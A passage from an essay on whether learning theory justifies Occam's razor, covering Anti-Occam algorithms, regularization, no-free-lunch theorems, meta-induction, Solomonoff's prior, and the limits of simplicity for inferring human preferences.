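The philosopher Daniel Herrmann turned Pearl's observation into a rival theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (Herrmann, 2020). For inputs of a given length, an Occam algorithm searches only the C simplest hypotheses, for some number C, while Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm searches only the C most complex. The union bound gives both the same sample size. Herrmann concludes that neither theorem justifies a preference about complexity, because if the original justified preferring simple hypotheses, the new one would justify preferring complex ones.

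A search can succeed only if at least one of the C hypotheses fits the data. Herrmann argues that Occam algorithms tacitly rely on a similarity assumption, which is that the class contains hypotheses close enough to the true rule to fit the sample. Under that assumption, any other set of C hypotheses would do as well as the simplest ones.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that "the most complex hypotheses" may not exist. Anyone can lengthen a description by adding pointless steps, so a hypothesis may have infinitely many descriptions and no longest one. Counting only the shortest description of each hypothesis would solve this, but finding that description is intractable for some classes of hypotheses. Shalizi disagrees with this part of the reply, arguing that the Anti-Occam algorithm is well defined but, like Occam algorithms, depends on how we represent the hypotheses.

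Keinath-Esmail and Louis also deny that Occam algorithms need the similarity assumption. An Occam algorithm can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the length limit until one fits the data. If the true rule takes ℓ bits, the search will include it by the time the limit reaches ℓ, and the class of hypotheses searched will still be small if ℓ is small. An Anti-Occam algorithm would have to start with the most complex hypotheses and work down. Since almost all functions are complex, a search that reaches down to a short rule includes nearly every function. For the twenty-box form, the Occam bound would then require about 14.5 million examples, almost fourteen times the number of different forms.

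This is a good objection to Herrmann's algorithm, but not to the point Herrmann wanted to make. We can list the scrambled rules in the order of the short rules they came from, and this list also starts small and grows gradually. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that other measures could replace description length, as long as they have a natural lowest value. They agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to believe simpler hypotheses, but value them as a practical way to organize a search when the learner knows little about the problem.

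Herrmann also complained that the theorem shows only that a class with an Occam algorithm is learnable, when the converse, that every learnable class has an Occam algorithm, would be more interesting. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved the converse in 1990 for many classes, namely those in which a rule with a finite list of exceptions still belongs to the class. In their version the permitted complexity of the hypothesis depended on δ, and Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, showed that the result also holds without this dependence. But the converse establishes only that an Occam algorithm exists for these classes, and another successful learner may predict just as well.

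### A defense of simple classes

Sterkenburg agrees that the theory gives no reason to prefer simple individual hypotheses, but argues that it does justify a preference for simple classes. By the fundamental theorem, a learner is guaranteed to find nearly the best hypothesis in its class, whatever the distribution, only if the class has a finite VC dimension. A lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee from the same amount of data. Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants such a guarantee has a reason to express their prior knowledge as a simple class, even without assuming that the truth is simple.

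However, the theorem limits only how far the risk of the chosen hypothesis can exceed the lowest risk in the class. Suppose the best straight-line boundary has a risk of 0.20 and the learner comes within 0.02 of it. In a richer class, the best boundary has a risk of 0.05 and the learner comes within 0.08. The simple class has the tighter guarantee, but the boundary chosen from it could have a risk as high as 0.22, compared with at most 0.13 for the richer class.

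Taken to its extreme, the argument would favor a class with only one hypothesis, which has a perfect guarantee because there is nothing to learn. Sterkenburg answers that we should make the class as simple as we can while still expecting, from prior knowledge, that it contains a good hypothesis.

I see nothing circular in this argument, but it is of little use to someone whose prior knowledge is too weak to justify choosing a small class.

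Deep learning is usually in this position, because engineers use large general-purpose networks and assume little about where the data come from.

### Trading fit for simplicity

In 2026, Sterkenburg extended the argument to regularization, which means adding a penalty for complexity to the training error. Suppose a learner considers polynomial boundaries of every degree. This class has infinite VC dimension, and Sterkenburg proves that minimizing training error alone can then fail at any large sample size. For each such size and each reference hypothesis, there is a distribution for which the learner's risk exceeds that of the reference by at least 1/48, with probability above 1/45. In the proof, the labels follow the reference hypothesis two-thirds of the time and are wrong otherwise. The class is so rich that the learner fits many of the wrong labels too.

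Structural risk minimization, with one class for each degree, avoids this. Its guarantee is weaker than the one for a single simple class because it depends on which class contains the best hypothesis.

This reasoning may be circular, because the guarantee is better when the user's division happens to put good hypotheses in the classes with small penalties. The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the domain. If he is right, regularization is justified only when the truth is already simple in the chosen sense.

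Sterkenburg replies that the learner has much to gain and little to lose. The table compares the bounds on how far the learner may fall short of the best hypothesis, given 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. It omits a constant factor shared by all the bounds.

| VC dimension of the smallest class containing the best hypothesis | With penalty | Without penalty |
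|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| 25 | 0.057 | 0.101 |
| 75 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.101 |

The penalty improves the bound for 95 of the 100 classes, and in the worst case it makes the bound about 2% larger. This is little help if the bound without a penalty was already too weak to be useful. But the learner can use the selected class's penalty and training error to judge the result. If the penalty is small, the training error is a good guide to the risk, so a low training error suggests a low risk and a high one is a reason to start again with different classes. If the penalty is large, that is a sign that the chosen order did not suit the problem.

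The reply gives a reason to regularize even to someone who doubts that the truth is simple. But Sterkenburg has no proof that every method with these guarantees must trade fit for simplicity, and mentions cross-validation as a possible exception. The argument also may not extend to techniques such as early stopping, in which engineers end training before the network fits the data fully. The theory also doesn't explain why very large networks can predict well without any explicit regularization.

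### Simplicity and the search for truth

All of these arguments concern prediction. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that Occam's razor should help us find the true theory, which is a different goal. For example, the number of ashtrays in a house may predict lung disease, but removing the ashtrays will not prevent it. The usual account of overfitting depends on noise in the data, and Kelly also wants a link between simplicity and truth that does not. Shalizi agrees that the razor is about truth, and notes that a model known to be wrong sometimes predicts better than the correct one.

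Kelly's own argument is about how efficiently a scientist reaches the truth. Suppose a box releases marbles from time to time, and a scientist wants to know the total it will release. The total is finite, but there is no deadline for the next marble, so the scientist can never be sure the last one has appeared. The simplest answer that fits the evidence is always the number of marbles seen so far. Kelly requires only that the scientist eventually settle on the true number, whatever it is.

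If no marbles appear, the scientist must eventually answer "zero", or they would never reach the truth if zero is correct. A marble may then appear. If no more follow, the scientist must eventually switch to "one", and then a second marble may appear. So k marbles can force any successful scientist to change their mind at least k times. A scientist who always gives the simplest answer changes their mind exactly k times, so no method has a better worst case.

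Now suppose the scientist starts with "three" before seeing any marbles. If none appear, they must eventually switch to "zero", which is one change of mind. For every possible total k, the marbles can then arrive as before and force k more changes, so the worst case is k + 1 instead of k. Preferring the simplest answer therefore minimizes the worst-case number of changes, without assuming that a small total is more likely than a large one.

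The comparison is between worst cases. If the box releases three marbles in quick succession, the scientist who started with "three" never changes their mind, while the one who followed the razor does so three times. To argue that such luck is rare, we would have to assume how probable each total is, and Kelly wants to avoid that kind of assumption.

The proof also gives no reason to believe the current simplest answer. After two marbles have appeared and a thousand days have passed without another, a third could still appear tomorrow. Norton classes this kind of argument as a case for economy of search, which is weaker than showing that simplicity is a sign of truth. Sterkenburg notes that one can also regard finding the truth as a goal of knowledge but finding it quickly as a practical concern.

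The argument is also difficult to apply to real theories. A marble is unmistakable and stays on the table once it appears, but a small effect in noisy measurements may turn out to be due to chance. Counting changes of mind also treats a correction after one day the same as one after fifty years. In *Occam's Razor*, a page of research notes, Shalizi calls Kelly's work nearly the only justification of the razor that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make massive assumptions about the world. But Shalizi finds some of the proofs' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, and expects further work can repair them.

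## Do no-free-lunch theorems rule out favouring simplicity without assumptions?

The no-free-lunch theorems were part of why Domingos doubted that simpler hypotheses predict better. The theorems rule out a proof that favouring simplicity improves prediction on every problem, or on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. How much this matters depends on whether there is any reason to weight all problems equally.

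### Why every learner has the same average

Cullen Schaffer presented a conservation law for generalization in 1994, and David Wolpert published a similar result, now the best-known version of the averaging theorem, in 1996. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the proof with bowls of oatmeal, though a loan form with three boxes works equally well as an example.

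There are eight ways to fill in this form. Suppose a learner sees that the bank refused all four forms with box 1 empty and approved the form with only box 1 ticked. The other three forms have box 1 and at least one other box ticked. The bank may approve or refuse each of these, so there are 2^3 = 8 ways to complete the table of decisions.

A learner that favours simple rules chooses "approve if box 1 is ticked" and predicts three approvals. A learner that avoids simple rules might choose "approve if box 1 is ticked and boxes 2 and 3 are empty", which also fits the data, and predict three refusals.

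| Approvals among the three unseen forms | Number of completions | Correct predictions, simple rule | Correct predictions, complicated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over the 8 completions | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other learner also averages 1.5 correct predictions on the three unseen forms. Each unseen form is approved in four of the eight completions and refused in the other four, so any prediction about it is correct in exactly four. Three predictions are therefore correct 12 times across the eight completions, and 12/8 = 1.5. This holds however the learner makes its predictions, even if it tosses a coin or chooses the rule with the most training errors.

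The same count works for any number of inputs. On the ten-box form, 2^924 functions fit a sample of 100 forms, and exactly half of them classify any given unseen form as approved. Averaged over these functions, every learner therefore classifies 462 of the 924 unseen forms correctly. This holds for every possible labelling of the sample, so it also holds on average over all of them.

The theorem counts only errors on unseen inputs and holds only for certain measures of error. Suppose the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and a prediction's error is its distance from the truth. If all outputs are equally likely, always predicting 1 gives an average error of 2/3, while always predicting 0 gives 1. But this advantage comes from choosing the middle value, not from simplicity.

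Experience with earlier problems doesn't help either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applies the same count to a series of problems. There are 256 possible rules for the three-box form. Suppose a learner has discovered the complete rules of nine banks, and all nine rules are simple. If every series of ten rules counts equally, the tenth bank is still equally likely to use any of the 256.

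Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution. In their example, each creature computes one fixed function and dies at its first mistake. If the initial population contains all functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Natural selection can produce a useful bias only if the initial population was already uneven.

### The worst-case version

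Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give a different no-free-lunch theorem in their 2014 textbook. For any learner and any number of training examples up to half the number of possible inputs, there is a problem on which the learner's expected risk is at least 1/4, although another learner has zero risk on it.

The proof starts by choosing 2m inputs and making them equally likely. The m examples reveal the labels of at most m of these inputs, so at least half remain unseen. On average over all 2^(2m) ways to label the inputs, the learner gets half of the unseen ones wrong. Its average risk is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼, so its risk is at least ¼ for some labeling. When that labeling is the correct one, a learner that always outputs it makes no mistakes.

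An average risk of 1/4 also means that bad results can't be very rare. Let p be the probability that the learner's risk is at least 1/8. Since risk never exceeds 1, the expected risk is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This bound must be at least 1/4, so p is at least 1/7.

Both proofs average over all labelings, but the worst-case proof does so only to show that a bad labeling exists, so its conclusion doesn't depend on how likely that labeling is. That conclusion also allows some learners to be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot about predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. For several types of computable learner and several standards of success, Belot proved that for every learner there is another learner that succeeds in all the same cases and some others, so no learner is best.

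The worst-case theorem also doesn't imply that a simplicity-seeking learner fails on simple problems. If the true rule for the twenty-box form has a description shorter than 100 bits, the Occam bound guarantees that 1,479 examples are probably enough for a risk of at most 5%. The worst-case theorem applies too, because 1,479 is far fewer than half of the 1,048,576 forms, so the learner has an expected risk of at least 25% on some rule. The two results are compatible because that rule has no description shorter than 100 bits.

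### Is the equal average an assumption?

Critics usually object that the averaging theorem gives every function equal weight. Bharat Rao, Diana Gordon and William Spears argued in 1995 that this describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for the last 1,000 years. If every sequence of colors has equal weight, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

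Very few functions have a pattern, because there are few short descriptions. For the ten-box form, fewer than one function in 2^20 (about a million) has a description at least 21 bits shorter than its full table. A saving of 21 bits is small, since a rule such as "approve if box 3 is ticked" saves hundreds. Averaging over all functions with equal weight is therefore almost the same as averaging over only the patternless ones.

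A learner can therefore also do very well on the compressible functions and lose almost nothing elsewhere. Suppose, generously, that a learner predicted every unseen form correctly for every function with a saving of 21 bits. By the theorem, its average over all functions would still be 50%, but its average on the remaining functions would only have to fall to about 49.99995%. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that one learner may do far better on a few functions while another does slightly better on the many others.

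However, the same arithmetic works for any other small set of functions. A learner could specialize in the scrambled rules from the previous section, which are extremely complicated but no more numerous than the short ones, and lose just as little performance on other functions. To prefer the simple rules, we need a reason to think they are more likely to come up.

Experience can supply that reason only if we assume that new cases will resemble old ones. According to artint.info's *Limitations*, part of an online textbook on AI, learning would be impossible if the world were random, so our ability to learn shows that it isn't. This is hard to dispute for the cases we have already seen, but the count by Ebtekar and colleagues leaves the assumption about new cases unsupported.

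The textbook also shows that a preference for simplicity depends on how we describe the inputs. Let x, y and z record whether each of three boxes is ticked. We could instead record three other facts about the same form:

- a: whether an odd number of the three boxes are ticked
- b: whether exactly one of boxes 1 and 2 is ticked
- c: whether exactly one of boxes 2 and 3 is ticked

Both descriptions identify every form uniquely. The rule "approve if an odd number of boxes are ticked" needs a large decision tree in terms of x, y and z, but in the other description it is just "approve if a". Conversely, the simple rule "approve if y" becomes complicated in terms of a, b and c, because box 2 is ticked exactly when an odd number of them are true. Someone who favors simple rules therefore has to assume that they have chosen a suitable description. The textbook replies that language and data formats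 have developed to be useful, so this assumption is often reasonable.

### Wolpert's answer

Wolpert agrees that some learners do better than others in practice. But he argues that it is not enough to point out that the real world gives functions unequal weights, because unequal weights could favor any learner. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, multiplying each function's weight by the learner's score on that function and adding up the results.

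For the three-box form, suppose the completion with three approvals has a weight of ½ and the other seven completions share the rest equally. The simple rule then gets 2.14 predictions right on average, and the complicated rule gets 0.86. If the completion with three refusals has the weight of ½ instead, the scores are swapped. Both sets of weights are unequal, so a defender of simplicity has to argue for the first set in particular.

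Wolpert also proved a version of the theorem that averages over all possible priors instead of all functions. If one learner does better than another under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. He concludes that the theorems don't depend on assuming a uniform prior, which gives every function equal weight.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2023) disagrees. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, he argues that averaging equally over priors is equivalent to using a uniform prior. Suppose a prior gives an unseen form probability p of approval. If all values of p from 0 to 1 count equally, their average is ½, which is what the uniform prior gives. Because expected error is a weighted average, averaging the priors and then calculating the expected error gives the same result as calculating the expected error under each prior and then averaging. Schurz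 is right about this. The new theorem gives equal weights to priors instead of outcomes, and we can ask what justifies those weights too.

Wolpert says he does not consider the uniform prior true, or even a good way to represent ignorance. He calls the theorems a mathematical tool for finding what can be proved about learners without assumptions. But in 1996 he wrote that anyone who uses a learning method has no formal justification for it unless they show that the true prior favors it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has the same burden if he wants to conclude that all learners are equivalent. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the true probability of a learning problem, as if the universe drew problems from a distribution.

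I think the theorem supports Wolpert's modest claim that logic alone can't prove simple hypotheses are better, but not his stronger claim that simple and complicated hypotheses are equally good choices. The stronger claim requires a reason to give all functions equal weight, and he doesn't offer one.

### Justification relative to a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a different way to reconcile the theorems with learning theory. In a no-free-lunch theorem, a learner is a fixed procedure that turns data into predictions. But many standard methods need a second input. Minimizing training error requires a hypothesis class, for example, and a Bayesian method requires a prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we should judge such methods by how well they perform relative to the class or prior that the user supplies.

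By this standard, minimizing training error is better than maximizing it, because only minimizing it is guaranteed to get close to the best hypothesis in a class of finite VC dimension. Similarly, a Bayesian whose prior expresses their real beliefs must expect the Bayesian method to predict at least as well as any other.

These guarantees don't contradict the averaging theorem, because even the best hypothesis in a small class predicts most functions poorly. One such class contains twenty rules, each of which copies or reverses one box of the ten-box form. For a typical function, the best of these rules is wrong on roughly 47% of the forms, so a learner can satisfy the guarantee and still do little better than guessing.

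Wolpert discusses a related puzzle about a learner that always outputs the same hypothesis. Suppose this hypothesis is correct on 100 randomly chosen forms. Learning theory guarantees that training error is probably close to risk, so the hypothesis should do well on the other 924 forms. But if all functions have equal weight, its expected error on those 924 forms is still 50%.

The guarantee applies before we see the results. A hypothesis that is right about half the time has about a 1 in 2^100 chance of getting 100 forms right. But fewer than one function in 2^700 agrees with the hypothesis on at least 95% of the forms, so under equal weights, luck is the more likely explanation of the perfect score. Anyone who takes the score as evidence that the hypothesis is good must already believe that good hypotheses are more common than that.

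Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that users must justify their choice of class, but deny that all learning rests on one general assumption that nature is regular. They follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who pointed out that every inference may need some assumption without all inferences needing the same one. A bank can defend its choice of class by what it knows about loans. That knowledge also came from experience and rests on further assumptions, so the demand for justification never ends. But in practice, researchers do argue about specific assumptions like these.

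This view explains how a learning method can be justified despite the no-free-lunch theorems, but it doesn't favour simplicity by itself. Users have to choose between a class of short rules and an equally small class of scrambled ones based on what they know about the problem.

### Learning which methods work

Schurz tries to do without such knowledge. His strategy, meta-induction, applies to a series of predictions in which the correct answer becomes known after each one. The meta-inductivist tracks how well other methods have predicted and uses that record to combine their next predictions.

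Copying whichever method has been most successful so far can fail badly. Suppose method A is right on even days, method B is right on odd days, and we copy A whenever they are tied. On day 1 we copy A, which is wrong. B is now ahead, so we copy B on day 2, when B is wrong and A is right. The two are then tied again and the pattern repeats, so we are wrong every day even though each method is right half the time.

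Schurz's preferred strategy avoids this by taking a weighted average of other methods' predictions. A method gets more weight the further its past success exceeds that of the meta-inductivist. Whatever the sequence of events, the strategy does at least as well in the long run as the best method whose predictions it can access, though it may do slightly worse in the short run.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for probabilistic predictions. Suppose ten methods each give a probability to the next event, and we mix them with initial weights of 1/10 each. The mixture then gives any sequence of events at least a tenth of the probability that the best method gives it. If we measure total loss as −log₂ of the probability given to the whole sequence, the mixture's loss exceeds the best method's by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. This limit does not depend on the number of predictions,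 and the proof assumes nothing about the events.

Wolpert accepts guarantees of this kind but thinks they concern a different question. The no-free-lunch theorem compares two learners' separate averages, while Schurz's guarantee compares their results on the same sequence. One learner can have a better worst case in this direct comparison even though both have the same average. Meta-induction still gets only half of its yes/no predictions right on average over all sequences. Wolpert adds that, under conventional Bayesian decision theory, an advantage in these direct comparisons is no reason to prefer a learner.

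He also constructs a case in which a sensible method loses to its opposite. One learner predicts the sample's more common label for every unseen case, and another predicts the less common label. Cross-validation chooses whichever does better on held-out data, and "anti-cross-validation" chooses whichever does worse. If all labels are the same, cross-validation is always right and its opposite is always wrong. But if the five sampled forms are all approvals and the three unseen forms are all refusals, the results are reversed.

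Schurz replies that his guarantee covers only accessible methods. In Wolpert's example, cross-validation has no access to the predictions of anti-cross-validation. A meta-inductivist who had access to them would come to follow anti-cross-validation if it kept winning. Schurz also objects to judging his strategy by the uniform average. For endless sequences, a uniform prior gives a total probability of zero to the worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods. He sees no reason to exclude these worlds in advance, since there are infinitely many of them and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance of succeeding.

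Meta-induction therefore offers a reason to learn from experience that doesn't require believing that the world is regular. But its guarantee is relative to the accessible methods, so if they all predict badly, the meta-inductivist may too. It also doesn't justify favouring simplicity, because the meta-inductivist will follow a complicated method if it has the best record.

Ebtekar and colleagues reintroduce a preference for simplicity by mixing all possible programs and giving more weight to shorter ones, as in Solomonoff's prior. They measure length relative to the information a learner already has, so a program counts as short if it can fetch what it needs from existing software and data. They prove that, up to a fixed constant, another predictor can do better only to the extent that its program contains additional information about the data being predicted. The full mixture isn't computable,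 so real systems could only approximate it.

### A problem that a simplicity prior does not solve

In the examples so far, we could break the tie between learners by giving simple functions more weight. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem where this doesn't work. The problem is whether an observer can infer what a person wants from what the person does.

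A policy π specifies the person's action in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer looks for a pair (p, R) that produces the observed behavior, that is, p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, π. Every pair of planner and reward function that fits π then makes the same predictions, so observing more behavior cannot distinguish between them. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

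Suppose a chess player usually plays well but makes some mistakes. The reasonable interpretation is that the player wants to win and plans imperfectly. Three degenerate pairs of goal and planning method produce the same moves, but we learn nothing useful about the player from them.

| Planner | Reward function | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs π | 0 for every action | The player wants nothing |
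| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The player wanted every move, including the mistakes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The player wanted to avoid every move made |

These pairs are also among the simplest. Anyone who has a program for a pair (p, R) can obtain π by running the planner on the reward function. This takes only a few extra instructions, say a bits, so

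K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

We can also build each degenerate pair from π with a few instructions. For example, finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop. If this adds at most b bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest, so none can be more than a + b bits simpler than a degenerate pair.

Opposite preferences raise a similar problem. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then applies p. Applying −p to the reward function −R again gives π, because the two reversals cancel. The chess player could therefore want to lose and be bad at it. This pair needs only a few more bits to describe than the reasonable one, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

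This matters to anyone who wants to act on the person's preferences, though it doesn't affect predictions of the person's behavior. Suppose the best plan for a helper scores 10 according to R, the worst scores −10, and the helper's actual plan scores 4. If R is correct, the plan falls short of the best by 6. If −R is correct, the plan scores −4 and the best possible score is 10, so it falls short by 14. For any plan, the two shortfalls add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues.

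The argument depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a language could be designed to give the reasonable pair the one-character program "0" and every other pair an extremely long program, and the theorem fails for that language. They therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that turn one pair into another add at most a small number of bits. How small is a matter of judgment, and they note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. But a language that favored the correct account of human preferences would already contain the information that the observer is trying to infer.

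Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence about human judgment. A reasonable account would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. A reasonable pair would therefore need information that isn't in the policy. If it needed 50 extra bits, a prior that halves the weight for each bit would make it about 10^15 times less probable than a degenerate pair. The result about opposite preferences doesn't depend on this conjecture.

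Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain among the simplest even if running time counts as well as program length, provided the planner can read the program for the reward function. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but a combination that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

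People judge each other's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them would be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

The process that produces the behavior is another possible source of evidence. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the program behind it estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behavior in the second. An observer who could read the program might be able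 to tell which goal she has. This works only if the program's variables represent what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labeled variables to read.

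## Which assumption makes simplicity pay, and is it true?

Simple hypotheses predict better if the rules behind the data tend to have short descriptions in the learner's language. Ray Solomonoff based a prior on this assumption in 1964. More recent measurements show that many real data sets are far more compressible than random ones, and that neural networks are biased toward simple functions even before training. These results make the assumption plausible for the problems researchers have tested, but nobody has proved that it holds in general, and a bias toward simplicity makes predictions worse on some problems.

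### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff considered a learner that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time. Each program is a rule that gives the next bit a probability, based on the bits so far. A program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. A program's weight is the probability that fair coin tosses spell it out. The weights add up to at most 1 because the language doesn't allow one program to be the beginning of another.

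To predict, the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to the bits seen so far, and averages the programs' forecasts using these new weights. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a one-line proof that this mixture is never much worse than any program in it. Let p(x) be the probability that a program gives to a whole sequence x, and M(x) the probability that the mixture gives to it. M(x) is a sum over all programs and none of its terms is negative, so it is at least as large as any single term:

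M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) p(x).

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x) + ℓ.

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the sequence is. The same calculation gave the 3.3-bit limit for a mixture of ten methods, but here the mixture contains every program.

Suppose a deterministic 100-bit program generates the sequence. It gives each correct bit a probability of 1, so its loss is zero and the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct next bit a probability of ½ or less, so it can predict the wrong bit at most 100 times, even if the sequence never ends.

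If the source is random but a 100-bit program computes its probabilities, the mixture's forecasts approach the true probabilities. By a standard inequality, a forecast of q when the true probability is p requires at least 2(p − q)²/ln 2 extra bits on average. The expected total of these extra bits is at most 100, so the expected sum of the squared errors is at most about 35. The expected number of forecasts that are wrong by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 3,500.

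The proof assumes only that the source is computable, not that it is simple. But a learner who always answers "½" loses exactly one bit per prediction, so the 100-bit guarantee improves on that only for sequences longer than 100 bits. If the shortest program for the source is as long as the data, the guarantee is no better than always answering "½".

Lattimore and Hutter also note that the bound limits how many errors occur, but not when they occur. For example, a short program can print a million 0s and then nothing but 1s. After the millionth 0, the mixture will assign a high probability to another 0, but the next bit will be 1. This matters for learners that receive all their training data at the start and no corrections afterward.

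The choice of training data matters for the same reason. In a version of one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, a loan form has four boxes and the bank approves every form with box 1 ticked. If the learner sees only the eight forms with box 1 empty, it sees eight refusals. The simplest rule that fits is probably "refuse everyone", which is wrong about all eight remaining forms. If coin tosses decide which forms the learner sees, the simplest fit is very likely to be the bank's rule. (With so few forms, the answer also depends on the programming language.)

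### A small free lunch

Lattimore and Hutter then replaced the equal weights in the no-free-lunch theorems with Solomonoff's prior. In their setup, a learner sees the yes/no labels of all but k of the 2^n possible inputs. They proved that, for large enough n, some learner has an expected error below 50% on the k unseen inputs.

When every label it has seen is "yes", this learner follows a special rule and predicts "yes" for the unseen inputs too. With k unseen inputs, there are 2^k ways to complete the table. The all-yes completion has a program that stays short as the table grows, so its weight never falls below some fixed level. A program for any other completion must specify where the exceptions are, so that completion's weight shrinks toward zero. For large tables, the learner is therefore almost always right in this case.

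In all other cases, it uses "always yes" or "always no", whichever has the lower expected error. The two expected errors add up to 100%, so the lower one is at most 50%. Including the special case, the average error is below 50%.

Lattimore and Hutter call their result "extremely weak". The whole advantage comes from one very regular kind of table, and the theorem doesn't show that the advantage is large enough to matter. They also point out that unequal weights don't guarantee an advantage, because all learners still have the same average under some unequal priors.

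### Why no computer can run the ideal predictor

Sterkenburg uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at each step and making the next bit whichever value has the lower probability. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor's log loss is at least one bit at every step. Solomonoff's mixture does succeed on all computable sequences, so no computer can run it.

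Supporters treat the mixture as an ideal that real methods can approximate, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Sterkenburg objects that every such approximation loses the guarantee that made the mixture an ideal. He adds that the advice to approximate it gives almost no guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation in a suitably chosen language.

### How much depends on the language?

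Changing the language changes description lengths by at most a constant, by the invariance theorem. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) shows that this bound does little to constrain simplicity rankings when data are finite. For any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, we can choose a universal language that ranks the hypotheses by simplicity in any order we like.

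Suppose we have seen a thousand 0s. Hypothesis A is "0 forever", and hypothesis B is "a thousand 0s, then 1 forever". In an ordinary programming language, A has the shorter program, say 20 bits. We can design a new language in which the one-bit program "0" produces B, and every other program consists of fifty-one 1s followed by an ordinary program. The new language can still express everything the ordinary one can, using at most 51 extra bits.

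In this language, B has a weight of ½ and A has a weight of 2^(−71). Both fit the thousand 0s perfectly, so the data don't change the ratio, and the learner predicts with near certainty that the next bit will be 1. If it is 0, the learner loses between 50 and 70 bits in one step. That 0 rules out B, and the learner continues as it would have in the ordinary language.

The theorem shows that enough data will eventually correct a bad choice of language. But we could have placed the switch in B after a billion 0s, or later than anyone will ever observe. Sterkenburg explains that the result depends on whether we fix the languages or the sequence first. If we fix two languages and then lengthen the sequence, the complexity per bit becomes the same in both, but if we fix the sequence and then choose the languages, the difference in complexity can be as large as we like.

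One response is to allow only natural languages, not contrived ones like this. Lattimore and Hutter expect the quirks of natural reference machines to stop mattering in their example once there are more than about 1,000 inputs. But Muhlstein argues that we can't use simplicity to decide which language is natural. Every language is the simplest by its own standard, because a program for any other language first needs an interpreter. Sterkenburg agrees that defenders would need a separate argument for a preferred language, and suspects that making it would amount to arguing for a particular inductive bias.

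His other criticism is that the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. The error bound requires only that every program have a positive weight. If a program has weight w, the mixture's extra loss compared with that program is at most −log₂ w, however that weight was chosen. We could give the largest weights to the scrambled rules from the earlier examples, and the mixture would still eventually succeed on every computable sequence. The weights determine which sequences it learns quickly, so favoring short programs helps only if they are more likely to be right.

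Muhlstein concludes that all learning starts from an initial guess, which people improve and pass on through science, culture and evolution. This is a plausible account of where good guesses come from, but it doesn't explain why past experience should be a guide to new problems. The no-free-lunch theorems apply again there.

### Simplicity relative to what a learner can use

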